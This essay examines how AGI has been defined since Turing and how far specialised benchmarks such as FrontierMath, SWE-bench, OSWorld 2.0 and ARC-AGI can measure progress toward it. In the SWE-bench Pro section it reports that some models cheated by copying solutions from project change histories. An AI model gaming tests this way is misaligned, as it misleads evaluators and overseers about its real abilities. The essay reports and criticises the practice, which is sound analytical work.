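# Measuring progress toward AGI: competing definitions, specialised benchmarks and how their results are combined

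## Where the term came from and what it is used to mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad ability at about the human level, as opposed to one that does a single job, such as playing chess or recognising speech. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made building AGI a corporate mission, and several competitors share the aim. The field has no accepted definition of AGI, and no test that would settle whether a given system qualifies. People therefore judge how close AI has come by looking at many separate tests, each covering one kind of ability.

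On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra and suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to. Two weeks later Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks faculties that others treat as essential. Both can be true of the same machine, because people have used the term to mean quite different things since it first appeared.

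### Turing's test

The mathematician Alan Turing had a similar problem with the word "think". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wrote that if the word's meaning lies in how people commonly use it, an opinion poll could settle whether machines can think, which he found absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

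Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an "average interrogator" would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. The forecast includes a judge, a time limit and a success rate, which is most of what is needed for an operational definition, one that states the test or observation used to decide whether a word applies.

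Turing recognised that a machine might do something worth calling thinking and still fail the test because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it would not matter if a machine could play the game well. A machine passing the test has not ended the dispute over AGI either. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a three-party version with five-minute text conversations, and judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of that year, for the human 73 per cent of the time, well above Turing's mark.

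For decades there were few other tests of machine intelligence. Legg and Hutter wrote in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that few researchers were even aware of alternatives to Turing's test and its many derivatives.

### Two coinages

The founders of AI research aimed at general ability from the start. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) outlined a two-month summer study for ten people at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. McCarthy and colleagues thought the main obstacle was their inability to write programs that took full advantage of existing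 computers, and they worried less about hardware.

Building human-level AI proved much harder than expected. In the 1970s funding agencies grew sceptical, and by the 1990s most of the field had turned to specific problems with checkable results and paying customers, such as speech recognition. Human-level AI became embarrassing to bring up. Ben Goertzel, who kept working on it, told Musser that people considered anyone who talked about building real thinking machines "a nutcase".

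The term AGI first appeared outside this circle, in a paper about arms races. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, used it for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that learn general knowledge and reason with it, and that could take the place of a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He thought a war machine that ran itself would still have limits, but probably far higher ones than any in history. The military setting has since dropped out of discussion. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) left out the words "industrial or military" when they quoted Gubrud's definition in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind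 paper.

The term caught on through a book title. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". As Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, tells it, he thought this too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel was not thrilled. In an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he said that the term lacked pizazz but was the best suggestion he got. (The dates vary a little. Burnell and colleagues, with Legg among them, put the suggestion in 2001 and the book in 2007; Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" and 2005.)

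In the book, AGI meant systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". This definition describes a research aim and doesn't compare the machine with humans or require it to take over any job.

Goertzel objects to "artificial" because the point is not just to build tools, to "general" because no real system will ever be totally general, and to "intelligence" because outside abstract mathematics nobody has a clear idea what it means. He kept "artificial general intelligence" anyway because it sounds like "AI" and recalls the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

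### A company's goal

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 gave the term its best-known definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition set an economic threshold and no longer explicitly required self-understanding or learning after the system's creation. OpenAI also promised in the charter that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Keeping this promise would require judging how close a project was to AGI, and the charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as the typical trigger.

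OpenAI has not kept to one wording. A news report that month, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), already paraphrased the goal as making machines smarter than people, which is a different claim. By April 2024, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page on OpenAI's site, defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. A very clever system that needed a person to direct every step could meet this later definition but not OpenAI's own 2018 definition.

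In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which kept the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but no longer defined the term. It used "AGI" twice, compared with twelve times in the charter. A German news report, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), described the change as a move from the future towards the present.

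### What the definitions leave open

Turning any of these phrases into a measurement requires deciding what to count, which humans to compare the system with, which tasks to include and how reliably the system must succeed. Most of the early definitions leave at least two of these choices open.

| Definition | What counts | Which humans | Which tasks | How reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, forecast of 1950 | Passing for a person | One human player; an average interrogator as judge | Anything that fits into typed conversation | At least 30% wrong identifications after five minutes |
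| Gubrud, 1997 | Replacing human minds at work | "The human brain" | Industrial and military operations | Not stated |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book, 2007 | Solving problems and learning to solve new ones | None | Varied complex problems | Not stated |
| OpenAI, charter of 2018 | Outperforming humans at work, with high autonomy | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Not stated |

People can disagree about whether a machine is AGI without being wrong about the machine, because they judge it by different criteria. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He treats range as separate from skill, so he considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator narrow despite its superhuman ability. Joscha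 Bach, another early AGI researcher, judges machines by how they learn. He says a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would still learn and reason better, whereas present systems have had to take in the entire internet. François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are based on a related idea, learning efficiency. Burnell and colleagues use cognitive abilities such as memory, attention and reasoning as their criteria, while the OpenAI charter defines AGI by output that somebody would pay for.

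The choice of tasks is just as open. "Most economically valuable work" doesn't specify a unit, and counting occupations, tasks, hours or wages would each give a different "most". It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* says that AGI at first covered anything a person can do, including making coffee and fixing a car, later only what a person can do at a computer, and more recently most of the economically valuable part of that. The article is loose on detail, since it puts the coinage in the mid-20th century, decades too early, and the charter's wording has no restriction to computers. But the narrowing it describes seems right, given that Gubrud's systems were supposed to run mines.

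Reliability gets the least attention, but it can matter a great deal. If a system gets each step of a twenty-step job right 95 per cent of the time, cannot correct its mistakes, and makes errors independently, it has about a 36 per cent chance of completing the whole job correctly (0.95²⁰). At 99 per cent per step, the chance is about 82 per cent. Whether such a system "can do" the job depends on the success rate required, which most definitions of AGI do not specify.

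Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which humans it is compared with. In an invented example, a system completes 70 out of 100 office tasks, which include bookkeeping, translation, debugging and summarising contracts. It counts as AGI if it beats the comparison group's median score on the same tasks. Adults drawn at random have a median of 40, so the system qualifies. It also qualifies, narrowly, against university graduates, who have a median of 68. But if the comparison group is professionals who each do only the tasks from their own trade, the median is 85 and the same system does not qualify.

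Hardly any individual human would meet the professional standard in this example. No accountant would score 85 on the full set, because she would fail most of the debugging. The standard may still be right for judging whether a system can replace a workforce, but it is a poor way to judge whether the system has the range of an ordinary mind.

### Seventy definitions of intelligence

The word "intelligence" has no settled definition either, though psychologists have been trying to define it for more than a century. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) opens with the remark that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers.

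Many of the disagreements about AGI already appear in older definitions of intelligence. Arthur Jensen defined intelligence as a general factor running through all kinds of performance, while Anne Anastasi considered it a composite of several functions. V. A. C. Henmon included knowledge already possessed, whereas Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". AI researchers split in a similar way, with Marvin Minsky defining it as the "ability to solve hard problems" and Roger Schank as "getting better over time". Howard Gardner required that the problems or products have value in some cultural setting, which is close to the phrase "economically valuable" in OpenAI's charter. In 1923, Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure.

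Legg and Hutter granted that no definition is objectively the correct one, but thought that many of the seventy put the same idea in different words. Their summary is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They take learning and understanding to be implicit in it, since an agent needs both to do well in many settings. It is a good summary, but to use it as a yardstick for AGI, someone still has to choose the environments and decide how wide the range must be. It also makes no reference to humans.

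### Basic terms of measurement

Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare one system with another. A benchmark is a bit like a school exam, but it can go wrong in ways that school exams mostly do not.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. The ceiling is often below 100 per cent because some of the official answers are wrong, so a gap between 97 and 98 per cent may not reflect a difference in ability.

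Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test items or close copies of them, so that its score partly reflects memory. The standard remedy is a held-out test, whose items are kept private, but Burnell and colleagues point out that many of the good benchmarks are fully public.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bar exams, for example, are meant to identify people who can practise law. They may do that tolerably well for people, whose other abilities can more or less be taken for granted, but a machine that passes may lack those abilities. David Rein, a computer scientist at the research organisation METR, told Science News that passing such an exam gives few guarantees of expert performance in messy real conditions.

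Test scores also depend on the software around a model. A language model usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and passes its earlier steps back to it, and the same model can score very differently in two harnesses. Burnell and colleagues think it best to test the whole system, since that is what people use and the parts are getting harder to separate. They admit that this has an awkward result: the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Results can also vary widely by chance when the same system repeats a task, so a score from a single run should be treated with some caution.

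A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the machine. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the machine. This is one possible comparison group, and a fairly modest one. Measuring the baseline is also expensive, because each new set of tasks needs a large new sample of people.

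Finally, AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. Science News gives the example of models that answered doctoral-level science questions but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". People have uneven abilities too, but someone who can answer such questions can nearly always count letters, and much of human testing relies on links like this between abilities. A high score in one area is weaker evidence of an AI system's ability in another. Averages can also mislead, because a system that scores 95 on half of the areas and 5 on the other half has the same average as a person who scores 50 on everything.

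## Specialised exams: Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and SWE-bench

Early tests of large language models covered as many subjects as possible. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent. GPT-3, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored about 44 per cent. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 86 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts.

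BIG-bench (2022) was even broader, with 204 tasks contributed by about 450 researchers. They included finding a checkmate in one move and guessing a film from a row of emoji. Later that year another group picked 23 tasks on which models still did worse than the average human rater, and published them as BIG-bench Hard. In the same paper, a model that wrote out its reasoning before answering beat the average rater on 17 of the 23.

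School mathematics tests also became easy for AI models. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI tested a model on simple word problems about five years ago and was delighted when it scored 55 per cent, against 60 per cent for a group of children aged nine to twelve. By 2023 the same exam was easy for the company's best model.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks and found that benchmarks saturate and are replaced within months. Developers rarely run new models on the old tests, and the old models came out before the new tests existed, so no fixed set of exams covers the whole period. Predicting the highest score that models will reach on a benchmark is also risky. Krakauer's fitted curve for GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, levelled off at 92 per cent, but GPT-6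 Astra has since scored 96 per cent.

Benchmark makers responded by choosing narrower subjects and much harder questions.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam. Its final version has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred academic subjects. Specialists wrote the questions, and the organisers kept only those that the leading models at the time got wrong. The answer to one published question is the number of paired tendons that a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Other questions are multiple-choice or require a short phrase. A language model checks each response against the answer key.

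The best models scored under 10 per cent at launch. These scores are a poor measure of the gap between models and human experts, because the organisers had removed most of the questions that models could answer. The later rise is more informative. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 57.2 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1, from the rival company Anthropic, scored 65.0 per cent, both with tools. The earlier models were tested without tools, so some of the gain comes from the tools.

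Some of the remaining questions may have wrong answers in the marking key. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse compared the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers with the scientific literature and found published evidence against about 29 per cent of them. A follow-up by the exam's organisers gave a lower figure. A model that answered every question correctly could therefore score well below 100 per cent.

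### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of original, mostly private problems written by mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. One sample problem is to find the value at 19 of a degree-19 polynomial defined by a list of properties, and the answer is a 25-digit number. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

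In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run Python code, up to a limit of a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). It then submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula, and earns one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Blindly guessing a 25-digit number is almost certain to fail, but because only the answer is graded, a model can earn the point by spotting a pattern it couldn't prove.

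When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent, and Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, which fits 40 out of 41 private problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra then solved the one Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated fourteen months after its launch.

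In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The figure rose after human checking, and the June release corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent of the original 350. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

The 5 per cent and 97.6 per cent scores therefore come from different sets of problems, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. A score of 5 per cent on the old set means two or three problems solved. Even if the best model at launch had solved the corrected versions of all 12 problems, which is a very generous assumption, it would have scored only about 35 per cent on the new set.

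The errors distorted judgements about what models could do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled well over a hundred runs by various models on Tiers 1 to 3. Together, the runs solved 57 per cent of the problems, and Epoch AI attributed the unsolved remainder largely to the models' limits. But more than 40 per cent of the problems in those tiers turned out to need correction or removal, so errors in the benchmark presumably explain why some problems went unsolved.

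OpenAI's role is a separate worry, because the company funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should do better on the problems the company could see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the opposite for Tier 4: GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the visible problems and 55 per cent of the hidden ones. On Tiers 1 to 3 it did somewhat better on the visible problems, 52 per cent against 42. Neither gap was statistically significant. This is decent evidence that the model did not benefit from OpenAI's access, though with so few problems it could not rule out a small benefit. The worry matters less for Astra, whose near-perfect score means it failed few, if any, of the hidden problems.

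### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench (2023) tests programming with real cases from the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from before anyone dealt with the request, and must change the code to resolve it. The change must pass the project's own tests, including some that failed before the human fix and others that already passed. The model does not see these tests and gets no credit if it fails any of them. In the original paper, the best model solved about 2 per cent of the cases.

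Many SWE-bench problems were vague or had unfair tests. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. The best score at the time was about 33 per cent. By February 2026 it had reached 80.9 per cent, but only six percentage points of that gain had come in the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark.

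OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138. The most common flaw was that passing the tests required details missing from the request. In one case, a working solution failed unless it included a function named `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the request. In another, the request described one bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three.

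OpenAI picked problems that a strong model tended to fail, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500, and the 362 problems OpenAI did not pick could include more flawed ones. Even 16 per cent is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, reported on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that failed those 82 problems and solved all the others would score about 84 per cent, so the leading models were already near the highest score they could legitimately reach.

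Contamination can raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included the name of a required parameter, recalled from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts word for word. Google's model did so for one problem given only its identification number.

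The tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests, and said they would have rejected many of them. Four people and 95 problems make a small sample, but the finding matters for anyone who reads the score as the share of programming work a model can do, because the benchmark measures only whether code passes the tests, and a project may still reject code that does.

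OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. It has 1,865 longer tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. The public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who reuses the code to share their own work, which Scale AI hoped would deter companies from training on them. Another 276 tasks come from start-ups' private code.

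The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, says an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public set. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI settled on roughly 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post based on a separate check of every task, reports that 15 to 24 per cent were unsolvable. This lower figure covers only tasks that models could not fairly solve, whereas OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so weak that incomplete fixes passed.

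The top model's score of 80.3 per cent looks odd given these audits. If 27.4 per cent of the tasks are broken, sound tasks account for at most 72.6 per cent, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The agent review attributed only about 30 broken tasks to weak tests. The remaining passes came from good guesses about unstated requirements, from memory or from cheating. There is some evidence of cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

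GPT-5 had the highest score on SWE-bench Pro at launch, 23.3 per cent, but Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* lists it at 36.3 per cent in runs with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. By October 2026 the best score depended on the task set and on who reported it. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by a vendor of coding tools, lists top scores of 61.5 per cent on Scale's standard public board, 51.5 per cent on Scale's private code and 89.9 per cent among developer-reported figures. Morph also says that Scale released a cleaned-up public set of 642 tasks in September.

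### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests AI agents on 108 desktop computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, collects receipts from an email account, matches them with bank records and finds the employee's details in an old report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, so the agent has to ask.

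A program checks the final state of the computer against a set of checkpoints, 27 per task on average, and a language model judges the few points that need it. The partial score is the average credit earned across tasks, and the binary score is the share of tasks with full credit. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8 per cent and a binary score of 20.6 per cent.

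These partial and binary scores come from the same runs, but neither can be calculated from the other. An agent that earns half the credit on every task and one that completes half the tasks but earns no credit on the rest both have a partial score of 50 per cent, but their binary scores are 0 and 50 per cent. The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could take several actions per step, GPT-5.5 led by 49.5 to 48.9 on partial credit but trailed by 13.0 to 18.2 on completed tasks.

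In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, though OpenAI says so only in its results table and not in the main text of the announcement. It should therefore be compared with the partial score of 54.8 per cent from the benchmark's launch about ten weeks earlier, not with the launch figure of 20.6 per cent. The comparison is still loose, because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the 82 tasks that work without internet access. On those tasks GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2 per cent, so Astra's lead was modest. OpenAI also notes that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for some of its published OSWorld 2.0 results.

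Small reporting choices add to the confusion. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses the 82-task set and scores one task as zero because the task's set-up failed. This could lower a score by up to 1.2 points, which is half of Astra's lead over Opus 5.

For AGI definitions based on replacing human work, the binary score seems the better guide, because an expense claim with 25 of 27 details right may still be rejected. At launch, agents fully completed none of the tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes, although they still earned plenty of partial credit on long tasks. Partial credit is more useful to someone developing an agent, because it separates a near miss from a complete failure.

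### How long the exams lasted

| Exam | Released | Best score at launch | Later best score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 86% (March 2023) | Saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 80.9% (February 2026) | OpenAI stopped reporting it after 18 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10%, without tools | 65.0%, with tools (September 2026) | In use |
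| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5%, old set | 97.6%, corrected set (September 2026) | Saturated after 14 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | 80.3% after eight months | OpenAI withdrew its support after ten months |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | 20.6% binary, 54.8% partial | 72.6% partial, 82 tasks (September 2026) | In use |

Harder questions did not make benchmarks last much longer. FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains research mathematics, lasted about half as long as MMLU, which a good student could partly answer. Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longest of the recent benchmarks, but if its answer key is as unreliable as FutureHouse found, some of its apparent difficulty comes from errors in the key.

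The audits came late in each benchmark's life because faulty problems are hard to notice when scores are low. If the best model scores 5 per cent, a third of the problems can be faulty without anyone noticing, since models fail the sound ones too. Once models can solve nearly all the sound problems, the faulty ones make up most of what is left and start to affect which model ranks first. Models also became good enough to help find the errors, as they did for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. A new benchmark may therefore have no known errors only because nobody has checked it yet.

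### Can exams stand for general ability?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that a set of exams could not measure general ability even if every item were sound. The title comes from a children's book in which the Sesame Street character Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. After many rooms of oddly sorted objects, he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

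Raji and colleagues were writing about ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, which researchers had come to treat as measures of progress in vision or language understanding as a whole. Estimating a general ability from a sample of tasks requires some idea of the full range of tasks and a sensible way of drawing from it. Nobody has a list of everything an intelligent system might do, so benchmark makers choose tasks that interest them or for which they have data. Adding more tasks does not make the collection representative. Raji and colleagues recommended using benchmarks for the specific things they test and studying systems in other ways as well.

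The exams in this section concentrate on mathematics, code and academic facts, where answers are either right or wrong and so are easy to mark. This also makes these subjects good for training, since a model can learn from its mistakes without a human judge. Exam makers and AI developers are therefore drawn to the same subjects, and scores there probably overstate what models can do where work is harder to mark.

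In *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences to check how well benchmark makers support their claims. Twenty-nine expert reviewers looked at what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored them. They found that many benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities with no agreed definition, such as reasoning or safety, and that only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. The review shows that weak construct validity is common, though not that every benchmark has it. A narrow test with a well-defined subject avoids the worst of the problem.

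The best reply to Raji and colleagues is that a narrow exam can support a clear claim about its own subject, and that other people can check that claim. The paper Humanity's Last Exam states that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed academic questions but would not by itself indicate AGI. Engineers could open a SWE-bench problem and identify the line in the tests that rejected good solutions. A similar audit of a score for "general understanding" is hard to imagine, because nobody could say which items were wrong.

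I think the reply succeeds for the individual exam, but it doesn't justify inferring general ability from several exams. That inference requires an argument for which exams to include and how much each should count, and this argument is hard to make for composite indices.

Epoch AI's next mathematics benchmark is even narrower. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on a website devoted to the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. To score, a model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The benchmark therefore has no answer key that could be wrong or leak, although a formal statement could still fail to capture the conjecture. With a budget of 300 dollars per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent.

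## ARC-AGI: testing how efficiently a system learns

A high exam score shows that a system has a skill, but not how much training the system needed to acquire it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system picks up new skills. The ARC-AGI benchmarks grew out of that paper. AI systems took about five years to catch up with the first of the three versions, sixteen months with the second and less than six months with the third.

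### How to buy a skill

AI researchers have mostly compared machines with people at particular tasks, such as chess. This kind of comparison works well between people, because a strong chess player must have learned the game, and the ability that let her learn it would have let her learn many other things. A program's skill at chess isn't much evidence of what else it could learn, because the skill may come from knowledge its programmers wrote into it, or from far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime.

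Chollet gives the extreme example of a program that stores every situation it has met with the right move, and in a new situation uses the move stored for the most similar one. It barely generalises, yet with unlimited training data it could master any video game. Developers can therefore raise a system's skill at a task as far as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge of the task, which Chollet calls priors. If they knew about the task in advance, the system's score may mainly reflect how much of either they added.

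He also argues that no intelligence is completely general, and compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and throw well too, so one could calculate a general fitness factor, but the fittest person alive would still be helpless on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits, since people are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest. Chollet therefore proposes to compare machines with people on tasks that people can learn, and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale.

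### Chollet's definition

In words, a system's intelligence is the efficiency with which it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how far the tasks force it to generalise. For a single task, the formula is roughly:

value of the task × skill level × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet adds this up over all the courses of training that bring the system to the chosen skill level, weighting each by its probability, so a system that reaches that level only half the time scores lower. He then averages the results over all the tasks in the range.

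Chollet defines the last three quantities precisely. A computer program can represent any solution to a task, and he measures them against the shortest program that performs well enough.

Priors are the share of this program that the system already contains before training. The share ranges from 0, when the starting system is no help in writing the solution, to 1, when it already contains the whole solution. Knowledge unrelated to the task doesn't count.

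Experience is the amount of new, relevant information that the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in ten lessons and then sits through ninety repeats, only the first ten count as experience, while all hundred count for a slow learner who needed them.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the starting system and the simplest program that did perfectly in training. Suppose the training data are two numbers, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits them is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if the test contains −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A program that stores both training numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets the answer right, but is longer. When the simplest rule from training still works in the test,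 the difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence.

The tester chooses the other two quantities. The skill level is the threshold at which the tester considers the task solved, and the value is the weight the tester gives the task. A tester interested in human-like intelligence would give no weight to tasks that don't matter to people.

In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.3. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1. The second starts with priors of 0.5 and needs experience of 0.1, so its ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. The second system learned from less data, but it is half as intelligent by Chollet's formula because it started with so much of the solution.

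Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system, since no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offered it as a guide for research and did not claim it was the one true definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet accepts the odd consequence that a system able to do a task well from the outset would score poorly, because it would have little left to learn. A machine built with the ability to do every human job would be AGI under OpenAI's charter but not very intelligent under Chollet's formula.

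### The puzzles of versions 1 and 2

Chollet's paper included a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second one, choosing its size and getting every cell right. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows until it meets a red obstacle and bounces off. In another, the answer is whichever shape appears most often.

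Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much. Solving them requires only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the notions people seem to be born with: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet tried to give people and machines the same priors and the same small amount of experience.

Scores on the benchmark rose slowly for years. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 20 per cent. Developers then scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but by early 2024 the best score was only about 34 per cent. Progress came from systems that adapted during the test, by reasoning at length, searching for a solution or training on the puzzle's own examples. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent at an estimated 200 dollars per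 puzzle, and 88 per cent at 20,000 dollars.

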